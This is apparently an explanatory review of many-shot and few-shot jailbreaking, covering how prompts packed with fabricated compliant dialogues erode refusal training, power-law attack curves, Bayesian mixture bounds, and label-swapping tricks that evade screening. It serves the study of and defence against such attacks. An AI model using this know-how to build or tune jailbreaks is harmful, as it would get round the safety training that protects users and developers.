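# Whether safety training constrains what language models learn in context

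## Safety training, in-context learning and how to read an attack curve

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the step. Developers train the models behind public chatbots to refuse harmful requests. The same models can pick up a task from examples in their prompt, the text that a user or a program supplies. When a prompt contains many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, a model trained to refuse such requests may follow the examples instead. Since 2023 researchers have tried to find out whether safety training limits this kind of learning or only raises the number of examples an attacker needs.

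### Pretrained models, chat models and refusals

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages in which developers build a model. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of pieces of data, including text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the numerical strengths of the connections inside its network) so that it predicts the data better. The result is called a pretrained model, or base model. It can continue a recipe, a court judgment or a threatening letter, because its training text includes all of these, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions.

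Post-training turns the base model into a chat model, which replies as an assistant. It mainly uses two methods, both of which change the model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a chosen set of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and the training process rewards the desirable ones and penalizes the rest. A chat product such as ChatGPT adds an interface to the model and often filters its inputs and outputs, so an attack that succeeds against the model can still fail against the product.

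Safety training is the part of post-training that deals with harmful requests. Traditionally, it has taught models to refuse them with a short reply. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's method. In the supervised stage, a model answers requests with a written safety policy in its prompt. A second model filters out the unsafe answers, and the rest become training examples with the policy removed from the prompt. Reinforcement learning follows. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward at this stage to the product of two scores between 0 and 1, one for safety and one for helpfulness. A clearly unsafe answer therefore gets no reward however useful it is, while a refusal that offers a safe alternative can get some.

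OpenAI made the change because it had found that refusals depended heavily on wording. Its earlier model o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting a fireworks compound, but refused when the researchers asked for the same information in a way that sounded more suspicious. Safety training sets a model's weights before anyone uses it, but the model's behavior still depends on the text it is given.

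### Learning from the prompt

In-context learning is when a model picks up a task or behavior from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. For example, if a prompt consists of the lines "bread: pain", "apple: pomme" and "cheese:", a capable model will very probably continue with "fromage", although nothing in the prompt mentions French or translation. What the model picks up doesn't carry over to a new prompt without the examples.

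*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, gave the standard account of in-context learning. It called each example in a prompt a demonstration, or shot, and compared prompts with none, one and a few. "A few" usually meant 10 to 100, because GPT-3's context window (the most text it could take in at once) held only 2,048 tokens. More demonstrations generally helped, and larger models gained more from them. The paper left open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or only recognizes one it encountered in pre-training. This matters for safety because if a model only needs to recognize harmful compliance, it must already be able to produce it.

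Context windows have since grown much longer. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5* lists a window of one million tokens for that model, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, a NeurIPS 2024 paper by Anil, Durmus and colleagues, studies an attack that long windows made possible. A jailbreak is any technique for getting around a model's safety training. In this one, the attacker fills a single prompt with dozens to hundreds of demonstrations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and puts the real request at the end.

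### Two ways to measure an attack

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer. A judge decides which answers count as harmful. The judge may be a person, a search for typical refusal phrases, or another language model with grading instructions. The choice of judge can affect the measured rate more than anything else does. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three models. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, and 2.7% when a language model graded the content of the answers. When the researchers read 50 answers from one of the models, they found that 31 just translated the request back into English.

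An attack's success rate also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity and the judge measures it accurately. Otherwise, the comparison is like a drug trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

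Negative log-likelihood needs no judge at the moment of measurement. The researcher fixes a harmful answer in advance, gives the model the prompt, and reads off the probability that the model assigns to exactly that answer. Minus the logarithm of the probability is the score. With demonstrations q₁, a₁ up to qₙ, aₙ (questions and their answers), a final request q and a chosen harmful answer a, it is

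−log P(a | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q),

and researchers average it over many requests and many sets of demonstrations. An answer that is certain scores 0. One with a probability of one half scores about 0.69, and one with a probability of one in a million scores 13.8. Lower therefore means that the harmful answer is more likely.

Negative log-likelihood is more informative than a count of successes when attacks almost always fail. If a few demonstrations raise the chance of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the negative log-likelihood falls noticeably, from 13.8 to 9.2, but a test with 256 requests would almost certainly record no successes before or after. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a single output either shows a behavior or does not, while the probability behind it is continuous. Many of the prompts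 they examined drew out the behavior with a probability above zero but below 1%.

Anil and colleagues measured both the attack success rate and the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers on Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. For requests about illegal or regulated goods, the success rate was zero with one, two, four and eight demonstrations, then 0.39% with sixteen (about one request in 256) and 11.72% with 32. Over the same range, the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers to such requests was already falling. Their judge agreed with human labels about 98% of the time, which is probably not accurate enough to distinguish a true success rate of 0.1% from one of 0.5%.

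Negative log-likelihood has its own weakness, because it measures the probability of only one particular wording. A model whose style has changed in training may give an old harmful answer a much lower probability and still produce an equally harmful one in different words. The scale also needs careful reading, because any exact long text is improbable. Anil and colleagues added up the score over all the tokens of an answer, and for paragraph-length answers the totals were still in the hundreds at 64 demonstrations, when the success rate for one type of request had reached 37%. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) instead reports an average per token, and on one of its datasets harmful answers began to appear at roughly 1.0, which corresponds to a probability of about 37% per token. There is no universal threshold, so researchers have to check the scores against actual answers to find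 the level at which an attack starts to work for each model and dataset.

### The power law

An attack curve plots the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers against the number of demonstrations, n. Anil and colleagues found that a simple formula, a power law, described the curves in their experiments:

expected negative log-likelihood = C·n^(−α) + K

- C sets the height of the curve. A larger C means that harmful answers are less likely to begin with.
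- α (alpha) sets how fast the curve falls. Each doubling of the number of demonstrations multiplies the first term by 2^(−α). With α = 0.2 that is a cut of about 13% per doubling, and with α = 0.1 about 7%.
- K is the floor. However many demonstrations the attacker adds, the curve only approaches K and never goes below it.

When K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives log(negative log-likelihood) = log C − α·log n, which is a straight line with slope −α on a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes. Researchers therefore call α the slope, or exponent, and describe the slope as steeper when the model learns the harmful behavior faster. When K is positive, the line bends and levels off.

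The intercept is the height of the line at its left end. Anil and colleagues describe it as a measure of how likely a harmful answer is with no demonstrations. Strictly, it is the value at one demonstration, where n^(−α) equals 1 and the formula gives C + K, or C if K is zero. The formula is undefined at n = 0 because it would require dividing by zero. Anil and colleagues also tried a variant, C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, in which the extra constant n_c sets roughly how many demonstrations it takes before the curve bends downward. This variant equals C + K at n = 0, and it fitted some of their data more closely.

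The power law is only one of the formulas that can describe these curves. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) fitted four formulas, including the two above, to the in-context learning curves of small models they had trained on artificial data. All four matched the observed curves about equally well. When the researchers fitted them to only the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest, the worst formula's error was more than twice that of the best, and the plain power law came second. This is a reason for some caution in predicting whether an attack would eventually work at untested lengths, since that requires extrapolating beyond the data.

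### Delay or limit

Suppose that an attack starts to work once the negative log-likelihood has come down to some target level L. With K = 0, setting the formula equal to L and solving for n gives the number of demonstrations the attacker needs:

n = (C/L)^(1/α)

If the starting point C is four times the target L and α = 0.2, then n = 4⁵ = 1,024. Safety training could increase this number by raising C, lowering α or raising the floor K. If it raises C by a quarter, C/L becomes 5 and n becomes 5⁵ = 3,125. If it halves α and leaves C unchanged, n becomes 4¹⁰, about one million. If it raises K to a positive value below L, n becomes (C/(L − K))^(1/α), and once K reaches L, no number of demonstrations is enough.

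The context length these counts require depends on how long each demonstration is. Anil and colleagues' longest prompts for harmful requests held 205 demonstrations in nearly 70,000 tokens, or roughly 340 tokens each.

| What safety training changes | Demonstrations needed | Approximate prompt length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (C/L = 4, α = 0.2, K = 0) | 1,024 | 350,000 |
| C rises by a quarter | 3,125 | 1.1 million |
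| K rises from 0 to half of L | 32,768 | 11 million |
| α falls by half | 1,048,576 | 360 million |
| K rises to L or higher | No number is enough | None |

A change in C alone delays the effect of the demonstrations, because the model learns from them at the same rate as before but from a safer starting point. On logarithmic axes the line moves up, which is equivalent to moving right. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes a similar sideways shift for a different intervention, which pushes a model's internal activity toward or away from a behavior while the model runs. A push toward the behavior moves the learning curve left, so the model needs fewer examples, and a push away moves it right.

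A lower α or a higher K limits the learning itself, while a higher C only delays it. The distinction is slightly blurred, because when K is zero and α is above zero, every target can eventually be reached, and a smaller α only increases the number of demonstrations needed. But that increase is large, and α also determines how much a higher C delays learning. Raising C by a quarter multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by about 3 when α is 0.2, about 9 when α is 0.1, and only about 1.7 when α is 0.4. The question is then whether safety training changes α or K, or only C.

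Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary of the work for general readers, reported that fine-tuning against the attack had "merely delayed" it. But if a model's context window is fixed, a long enough delay can prevent the attack, because the demonstrations it needs no longer fit. A window of one million tokens holds about 2,900 demonstrations of 340 tokens each. In the example, a 25% increase in C would raise the number of demonstrations needed from 1,024 to 3,125, which is too many for that window.

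Anil and colleagues accept that a higher starting point might be enough for models with bounded context windows, but they object that an attacker can combine the demonstrations with another jailbreak that lowers C again. In the example, reducing C by one fifth would cancel the whole gain. More demonstrations would also fit if they were shorter, and a later model may have a longer window. A developer could instead shorten the window, which Anthropic called the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely, but users would lose the benefit of long inputs.

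## A few harmful demonstrations against refusal training

Attacks that use demonstrations don't always need a long prompt. In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (October 2023), Wei and colleagues got models to answer harmful requests with twenty demonstrations or fewer. At the time, many chat models could take in only a few thousand tokens. The paper also gives a mathematical argument for why the attack works. If the argument is right, an attacker may need only a handful of extra demonstrations to offset training that makes a model a thousand times less likely to misbehave.

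### The In-Context Attack

Wei and colleagues called their method the In-Context Attack. It has the same structure as the later many-shot jailbreaking but uses far fewer demonstrations. The attacker only needs to be able to send the model text and doesn't need access to its weights. Wei and colleagues also tried using demonstrations of refusals as a defense.

They tested the attack on four models: Vicuna, which academic researchers had fine-tuned from Meta's Llama on user-shared conversations; Meta's own Llama-2; Alibaba's Qwen; and OpenAI's GPT-4. In the May 2024 revision of the paper, ten demonstrations raised the attack success rate from 1% to 87% on Vicuna and from 0% to 58% on Llama-2. The rate on GPT-4 reached 81%, but with twenty demonstrations, so that figure isn't directly comparable with the other two.

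These numbers are now mainly of historical interest, because all four models have successors and such prompts barely affect some newer models. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026) found that the compliance rate of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B stayed low with up to 128 demonstrations.

Llama-2 had received much more safety training than Vicuna, and ten demonstrations worked on it less often. Safety training may have slowed Llama-2's learning, or Llama-2 may have learned just as fast from a safer starting point. Success rates at one or two prompt lengths aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, but the theory Wei and colleagues proposed makes a prediction.

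### The model as a mixture

The theory rests on an idea about pre-training. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, treated the text that a model learns from as a mixture of hidden tasks. They proved that, under mild assumptions, a model can learn one of these tasks efficiently from demonstrations. Wei and colleagues applied the idea to safety, with a mixture of only two parts:

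P = λ·P_H + (1 − λ)·P_S

P is the probability that the model gives to a piece of text. P_H is a harmful distribution, which complies with harmful requests, and P_S is a safe one, which refuses them. The weight λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the model is harmful before anyone prompts it. It is as if the model had two possible writers and picked the harmful one with probability λ. A prompt is then evidence about which writer is at work. Three assumptions turn this picture into a theorem:

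- Each demonstration is independent of the others, so the probability of the whole set is the product of the individual probabilities.
- The context doesn't change either writer. The harmful one answers the final request in the same way after fifty demonstrations as after none, and only the weights of the two writers move.
- The writers are distinguishable. A harmful demonstration is more probable under P_H than under P_S, and the logarithm of the ratio averages at least Δ (delta). This average is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are.

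The derivation takes four steps:

1. Before any demonstrations, the odds that the harmful writer is at work are λ/(1 − λ).
2. By Bayes' rule, each demonstration multiplies the odds by the ratio of its two probabilities, which is typically e^Δ or more. After k demonstrations the odds are at least e^(kΔ)·λ/(1 − λ).
3. The weight remaining on the safe writer is therefore at most e^(−kΔ)/λ.
4. The model's answers differ from the harmful writer's answers by at most twice that weight, if one adds up the differences in probability over all possible answers. Requiring this total to be no more than a small number ε (epsilon) and solving for k gives the bound.

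k ≥ (1/Δ)·(ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε))

With Δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, a model with λ = 0.001 needs about 10 demonstrations before it behaves almost like its harmful part, and a model with λ = 0.000001 needs about 17. The second model is a thousand times safer at the start, but the attacker needs only about seven more demonstrations because λ enters the formula only through its logarithm.

Δ matters far more than λ. In the theory, λ sets the starting point and Δ sets the speed of learning, so training that only lowers λ delays the attack. If safety training left λ at 0.001 but cut Δ from 1 to 0.5, the attacker would need 20 demonstrations, more than the thousandfold cut in λ achieves.

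The published success rates give a very rough estimate of Δ if we assume that the success rate equals the weight on the harmful writer. On Vicuna, the rise from 1% to 87% multiplies the odds by about 660. Spread evenly over ten demonstrations, that is a factor of 1.9 each, or Δ ≈ 0.65. If Llama-2 learned at the same speed and reached 58% after ten demonstrations, it must have started at about 0.2%, which a test with 100 requests would most likely record as 0%. The results are therefore compatible with both models learning equally fast from different starting points, but they don't establish it, because many different curves fit two points and an average over many requests hides differences between requests.

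### Rare behaviors and long prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, had published a more general version of the argument six months earlier. They give every sentence a score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) for some behavior, such as politeness. They then split the model into a well-behaved and an ill-behaved part, with a weight on the ill-behaved part that plays the role of λ. Their theorem needs two conditions:

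- The ill-behaved part has an expected score of γ (gamma) or lower after any prompt, where γ is negative.
- On text that the ill-behaved part produces, each new sentence distinguishes it from the well-behaved part by more than β (beta) on average, however long the text already is.

Then there is a prompt of (1/β)·(ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) sentences that brings the expected score of the whole model below γ + ε. Apart from a constant, this is the formula for the number of demonstrations, applied to sentences. Wolf and colleagues conclude that any training that makes a behavior rarer without removing it leaves the model vulnerable to a long enough prompt.

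They extend the result to some common safeguards. If a developer puts instructions to behave well before the user's text, the prompt length that guarantees misbehavior grows only in proportion to the length of those instructions. Generating n answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds (ln n)/β sentences to that length, which is fewer than five for 100 answers when β = 1. In a conversation, the model's refusals enter the text and count as evidence for its well-behaved part, so the attacker needs more text than in a single prompt.

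The theorem proves that a suitable prompt exists, but not that an attacker can find it. The proof builds the prompt by sampling text from the ill-behaved part, and nobody knows how to extract such a part from a real model. For their experiments, Wolf and colleagues substituted a copy of Llama 2 13B chat that they had fine-tuned to be disagreeable. Text from the copy made the original model disagreeable too. Their fitted values implied that this would take about three sentences, and the observed number was similar.

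When they repeated the experiment on a pretrained model, their estimate of β was five times smaller than for the chat model. Reinforcement learning may therefore make a bad behavior rarer but also easier to distinguish from normal behavior. If training cut λ from 0.001 to 0.000001 but raised Δ from 1 to 5, the earlier example would need 4 demonstrations instead of 10, and the trained model would be easier to attack.

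Wolf and colleagues offer this only as a conjecture, and the evidence for it is thin. It covers two behaviors (disagreeableness and hostility to immigration), relies on stand-ins for the ill-behaved part, and compares prompts in different formats, because the markers that separate turns for the chat model have no special meaning for the pretrained one. Still, the conjecture shows why λ alone isn't enough to judge how safe a model is.

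### How well the assumptions hold

Wolf and colleagues point out that a model can easily be written as two distributions by sorting the sources of its training text into two groups and adding up each group. It is harder to show that the two groups stay distinct and that the harmful one stays harmful in every context. To support the two-part view, they trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two LLaMA models. Across 100 behaviors, the classifiers distinguished desirable from undesirable statements with an average accuracy of about 95%. This is good evidence that the models represent the difference, but much weaker evidence that they generate text by drawing from two separate distributions. The step that turns internal activity into probabilities is nonlinear, so two clusters inside the model don't automatically become two output distributions. To get a mixture, Wolf and colleagues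 had to assign every term that combined both clusters to the well-behaved part.

Anthropic's recent *persona selection model* is similar to the mixture idea but has many more than two parts. In this account, a model learns many human-like characters in pre-training, including the Assistant. Post-training promotes helpful responses by the Assistant and suppresses harmful ones. Training could then change what the Assistant is like as well as how readily the model plays it, and a single number λ can't represent both.

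The independence assumption fails in at least some models, which give more weight to recent demonstrations. If demonstrations were independent, their order wouldn't matter, because a product is the same in any order. Dai and Patel gave models 32 harmful and 32 harmless demonstrations in different orders. When the harmful ones came last instead of first, compliance was higher by about 35 percentage points on Google's Gemma-4-31B, 19 on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and 13 on OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

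Context also seems to change the model's parts themselves. In another of Dai and Patel's tests, every demonstrated answer began with the word "Answer:". When Llama-3.1-8B refused the final request, it began 86.9% of its refusals with that word. It had learned from the demonstrations how to phrase a refusal, which would be impossible if its safe part ignored the context. This is less of a problem for the theorem of Wolf and colleagues, because it lets both parts depend on the preceding text.

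Demonstrations also seem to have diminishing returns. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* fits a mixture of two states to Llama-3.1-8B's yes-or-no answers as the model picks up five personas, such as a psychopathic one, from demonstrations. The predicted probabilities correlated at 0.98 with held-out measurements, which strongly supports the general picture. But in the fit, the evidence from N demonstrations grows as N raised to a power below 1, whereas in the theorem it grows in proportion to N.

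If evidence grew with the square root of the number of demonstrations, the earlier counts of about 10 and 17 would become roughly 98 and 283. After a thousandfold cut in λ, the attacker would then need about 185 extra demonstrations instead of seven. Safety training would still only delay the attack, but the delay would be long enough to matter for a model with a short context window.

The theorem also requires λ to be above zero. Making λ very small doesn't help the developer much. With Δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, 233 demonstrations are enough even when λ = 10^(−100). An exact zero is hard to reach because the last step of a standard language model gives every token a probability above zero. However, the theorem requires a coherent harmful writer, and a tiny probability for each harmful sentence doesn't amount to one.

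Measurements so far fit the view that training and filtering reduce harmful outputs without eliminating them. Dutt (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, estimated how often a range of current models still produced harmful outputs with added filters that had limited computing power. More filtering lowered the rate, but the rate leveled off above zero across the models and filter types.

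A developer could instead try to keep the harmful material out of pre-training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models lacked the knowledge, and fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text did little to restore it, but they could still use the information when a prompt supplied it. The experiment tested knowledge, and willingness to comply may work differently. Still, it points to a gap in the mixture theory, where a part with zero weight stays at zero whatever the prompt contains. A real model can take something from its context that its weights lack, so λ = 0 might not be enough to protect it.

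### What a failed attack can hide

Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning, Can It Break Safety?*, tried an attack with demonstrations on Vicuna-7B, Starling-7B (an open chat model from Berkeley researchers) and Llama models. It worked on Vicuna and Starling but failed on Llama, although the demonstrations still raised the log-likelihood of harmful answers on the Llama models.

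The mixture shows how both findings can be true at once. With Δ = 1, the weight on the harmful writer grows as follows:

| Harmful demonstrations | Weight if λ = 0.001 | Weight if λ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 13% | 0.015% |
| 10 | 96% | 2.2% |
| 15 | over 99.9% | 77% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

Five demonstrations multiply the odds by 148 in both columns. The effect is obvious in the less safe model, where about one answer in eight is now harmful. In the safer model the chance is still only about one in 6,700, too low to show up in a typical count of successes. With ten more demonstrations, the same model, which had seemed immune, gives harmful answers most of the time. The weight follows an S-shaped curve as the number of demonstrations grows, so a failed attack may have used too few demonstrations to get past the flat part at the bottom.

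This effect may not be visible in the refusals. Dai and Patel also ran a test in which every demonstrated answer opened with the same cheerful offer of help. Gemma-4-31B copied the opening in 52.1% of its compliant answers and 0.1% of its refusals. Someone who read only the refusals would conclude that the demonstrations had no effect, even though they had raised this model's rate of compliance considerably.

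The Llama results are harder to interpret than the others. Wei and colleagues reported a 58% attack success rate on Llama-2 with ten demonstrations, while Xhonneux and colleagues reported that the attack failed on their Llama models. Such attacks can differ in their demonstrations, formatting and judges, any of which might explain the different results. Xhonneux and colleagues also found that the probability of a harmful answer eventually stopped rising. They judged the Llama models safe even with very many demonstrations, which contradicts other work from the same period.

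Such a plateau would be a real limit, equivalent to a high floor K in the attack curve, but the simple form of the mixture theorem rules it out. A plateau becomes possible if the evidence from each new demonstration shrinks quickly enough. Wolf and colleagues show that their theorem still holds, with longer prompts, when the evidence from the nth sentence shrinks as 1/n^η with η below 1, because the total evidence still grows without bound. If η is above 1, the total has a ceiling, and a model with a small enough λ could stay safe at any prompt length.

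Such a ceiling is hard to distinguish from slow learning when the range of demonstrations is limited. A plateau with one set of demonstrations also doesn't show that a better set would level off at the same point. In 2024, other researchers overcame Llama-2's resistance with a stronger attack that still used only a few demonstrations.

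## How harmful answers become likelier as demonstrations are added

During 2023 the largest context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million. Anil and colleagues used the longer windows to increase the number of demonstrations in an attack from a handful to as many as 256. They measured how harmful answers become more likely as demonstrations are added, and later researchers studying safety training tried to change that relationship.

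### Three tests and five models

The researchers generated the demonstrations with an Anthropic model that follows instructions but has had no safety training. They shuffled the questions and answers and formatted them as a conversation between a user and an assistant. An attacker would need access to the model's API, because ChatGPT and Claude.ai didn't let users insert an invented conversation history.

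There were three kinds of test:

- Harmful requests: about 10,000 questions in four categories (violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods).
- Malevolent personality: yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism.
- Insults: 568 harmless questions, on subjects such as cooking and Cantonese opera, which the assistant in the demonstrations answers with abuse.

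A harmful request usually calls for a long, specific answer, while a personality question needs only one word. In the insults test, the question is harmless, so a model that had only learned to recognize dangerous requests would have no reason to refuse.

The personality test covered five models: Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, and the small open model Mistral 7B. It excluded Google's models because the probabilities of their answers weren't available. For the other two tests, the main results come from Claude 2.0 alone.

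When measuring success rates, the researchers used the same final requests at every prompt length and made the shorter prompts by cutting demonstrations from the longer ones. This removes much of the random variation between points on a curve. But prompts at neighboring points then share most of their text, so a smooth curve is weaker evidence than it would be if the prompts had been sampled independently.

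### From rare to frequent success

Anil and colleagues sum up the results for Claude 2.0 by saying that the attack fails completely with 5 demonstrations and works consistently with 256. Their detailed figures for harmful requests, which stop at 205 demonstrations, are less clear-cut:

| Demonstrations | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
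| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to fewer than half of the violent or hateful requests, even with the longest prompts. Harmful answers were more common in the other tests. The rate of insults passed 50% at around 8 demonstrations and 90% at 256. With about 128 demonstrations, all five models gave the harmful answer to the psychopathy questions almost every time, although Llama 2's context window of 4,096 tokens limited how many demonstrations it could take.

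The researchers report that the rate of harmful answers did not plateau up to nearly 70,000 tokens. This is clear for three of the categories. For discrimination, the rate rose by only 3 percentage points between 128 and 205 demonstrations, or about eight more requests out of 256, which is too small a change to distinguish slow growth from a plateau.

The table also allows a rough test of the mixture theory, in which every harmful demonstration multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by about the same factor. For deception, the odds rose 3.6-fold between 16 and 32 demonstrations. At that rate, going from 64 to 128 should have multiplied them by about 170, but the actual factor was 1.8. Averaging across requests may explain part of the slowdown, because the model starts answering the easier ones first. Still, the simple version of the theory, in which every demonstration adds the same evidence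 and all requests are alike, doesn't fit these numbers.

The negative log-likelihood of harmful answers followed a power law on all three tests. The fitted exponents were similar across the four categories of harmful request, despite their very different content. Claude 2.0 therefore seems to have learned from the demonstrations about equally fast whichever rule they broke. But the demonstrations in all four categories came from the same model and had the same format, which could also have made the exponents similar.

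### The same law on harmless tasks

If many-shot jailbreaking is ordinary in-context learning applied to harmful material, harmless tasks should produce similar curves. Anil and colleagues tested this on six standard question-answering datasets unrelated to safety, including trivia, logic problems and common-sense questions. The negative log-likelihood of the target answers again followed a power law in the number of demonstrations.

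If a model uses the same parts of its network to learn harmful behavior and useful tasks in context, training that stops it from learning the harmful behavior could also damage its ability to learn the useful tasks.

However, the similar curves are only weak evidence for a shared mechanism. A power law with adjustable constants can fit many smoothly falling curves, and Arora and colleagues matched its accuracy with a formula derived from Bayesian updating. Different mechanisms can also produce the same power law. The comparison also changes both the task and the model, because the harmless tests used the pretrained model from which Anthropic had made Claude 2.0, while the attacks targeted Claude 2.0 itself.

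A more direct test would be to find the components that a model uses for harmless in-context learning, switch them off, and see whether the attack stops working. Anil and colleagues didn't do this. Two years later, *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) still said that existing studies had established the vulnerability but not explained it. It proposes that demonstrations cause a drift inside the model similar to the effect of fine-tuning.

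### Why averaging can produce a power law

Anil and colleagues also asked whether a simple mechanism could produce a power law. They started with the induction head, a type of attention head. Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, contain many attention heads, each of which passes a weighted average of information from earlier tokens to a later one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. If a text contains "Mr Dursley" and later "Mr" again, an induction head makes "Dursley" a more likely continuation.

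*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) linked induction heads to scaling laws, suggesting that one-layer models improve along a different curve from deeper models because they lack these heads. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, describe induction heads as particularly important for in-context learning, but they studied them in very small transformers.

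The simplified model extends the idea from copying a token to copying a task. For example, a prompt might pair things with their colors, such as "grass: green" and "blood: red", and end with "sky:".

1. The early layers collect the information in each demonstration at its last token. For "blood: red", this is a mixture of the general task (name the color) and something specific to the example (say "red").
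2. A single attention head in a middle layer gives equal weight to all n demonstrations and averages what it finds: hₙ = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)/n, where v₁ is the contribution of the first demonstration, and so on.
3. As n grows, the specific parts cancel out and hₙ approaches v, the contribution of an average demonstration. The remaining random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it does for the average of any random sample.
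4. The later layers combine hₙ with the final question and produce an answer. A small error in hₙ changes the probability of that answer in two ways, one proportional to the error and one proportional to its square. Over many random prompts, the first effect averages to zero because errors in opposite directions cancel. The second remains, and it shrinks as (1/√n)², which is 1/n.

The expected success rate is therefore approximately

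success rate after n demonstrations = limit + constant/n,

a power law with exponent 1. If the limit is above zero, the negative log-likelihood follows a power law with the same exponent.

A second mechanism gives the same result. An attention head always puts some attention on the start-of-text marker, which contains no information about the task. With n demonstrations, the marker's share of the attention and its influence on the answer both shrink roughly as 1/n.

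In their April 2024 preprint, Anil and colleagues derived an exponent of 1/2 for ordinary prompts and 1 only for exact repetition of the same text. The published version corrects this by accounting for how the effect proportional to the error averages out.

The derivation shows that simple averaging can produce a power law, but the predicted curve doesn't fit the measurements well. If the gap to the limit shrinks as 1/n, each doubling of the demonstrations should bring half the gain of the previous one. But for deception, the three doublings between 16 and 128 demonstrations added 12.5, 18.4 and 14.5 percentage points. The approximation holds only when n is large, so it may not apply where the attack is just beginning to work. The derivation also always gives an exponent of 1, so it can't explain why some models learn faster than others.

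The derivation also doesn't imply that an attack will always succeed given enough demonstrations. The probability of a harmful answer approaches a limit, which can take any value and depends on how the later layers respond to the averaged information. If safety training changed that response so that the limit was very low, the attack curve would have a high floor, K, and longer prompts would not bring the curve below it.

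### Larger models and steeper slopes

Anil and colleagues attacked models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, each trained with reinforcement learning. The larger models had larger exponents, so they needed fewer demonstrations to reach the same probability of a harmful answer.

Even a modest change in the exponent can greatly change how many demonstrations an attacker needs. In the earlier example, where the starting point was four times the target, the attacker needed 1,024 demonstrations with an exponent of 0.2 but would need only 256 with an exponent of 0.25.

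In their summary for general readers, Anil and colleagues tentatively suggest that the attack is more efficient on larger models because these tend to be better at in-context learning, at least on some tasks, and so would also learn better from harmful examples. If so, developers who build larger models to improve learning from prompts also make the attack more efficient, unless they find a way to separate the two.

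On an older family of Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, the researchers found a different pattern for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. A formula with the same exponent for every model size described those curves accurately, and size affected only the floor. The formula didn't seem to work for the psychopathy questions. Depending on the task, a larger model may therefore learn faster from the prompt, or it may learn at the same speed and reach a better final level.

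### Changes that move the starting point

A developer could easily detect a many-shot attack by screening for the repeated labels that mark the user's and the assistant's turns, so Anil and colleagues tried three alternatives on the insults test: swapping the two labels, translating them into another language, and replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". All three changed the starting point of the curve substantially but left its slope nearly the same.

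The altered labels seemed to make the attack stronger. The researchers suggest this may be because safety training used conversations with the standard labels, so the new formats would be unfamiliar. If so, some of the protection depends on a conversation's format as well as its content.

They also examined how a model handles unfamiliar speaker labels. They calculated the average difference in internal activity between the user's label and the assistant's across 1,000 ordinary conversations. Then they replaced the labels in other conversations with unrelated words, such as "banana" and "orange". Within the first few exchanges, the internal activity at these words came to resemble that at the real labels. The model had learned from context which word stood for which speaker, even when the assistant spoke first, an order that wasn't in its training data.

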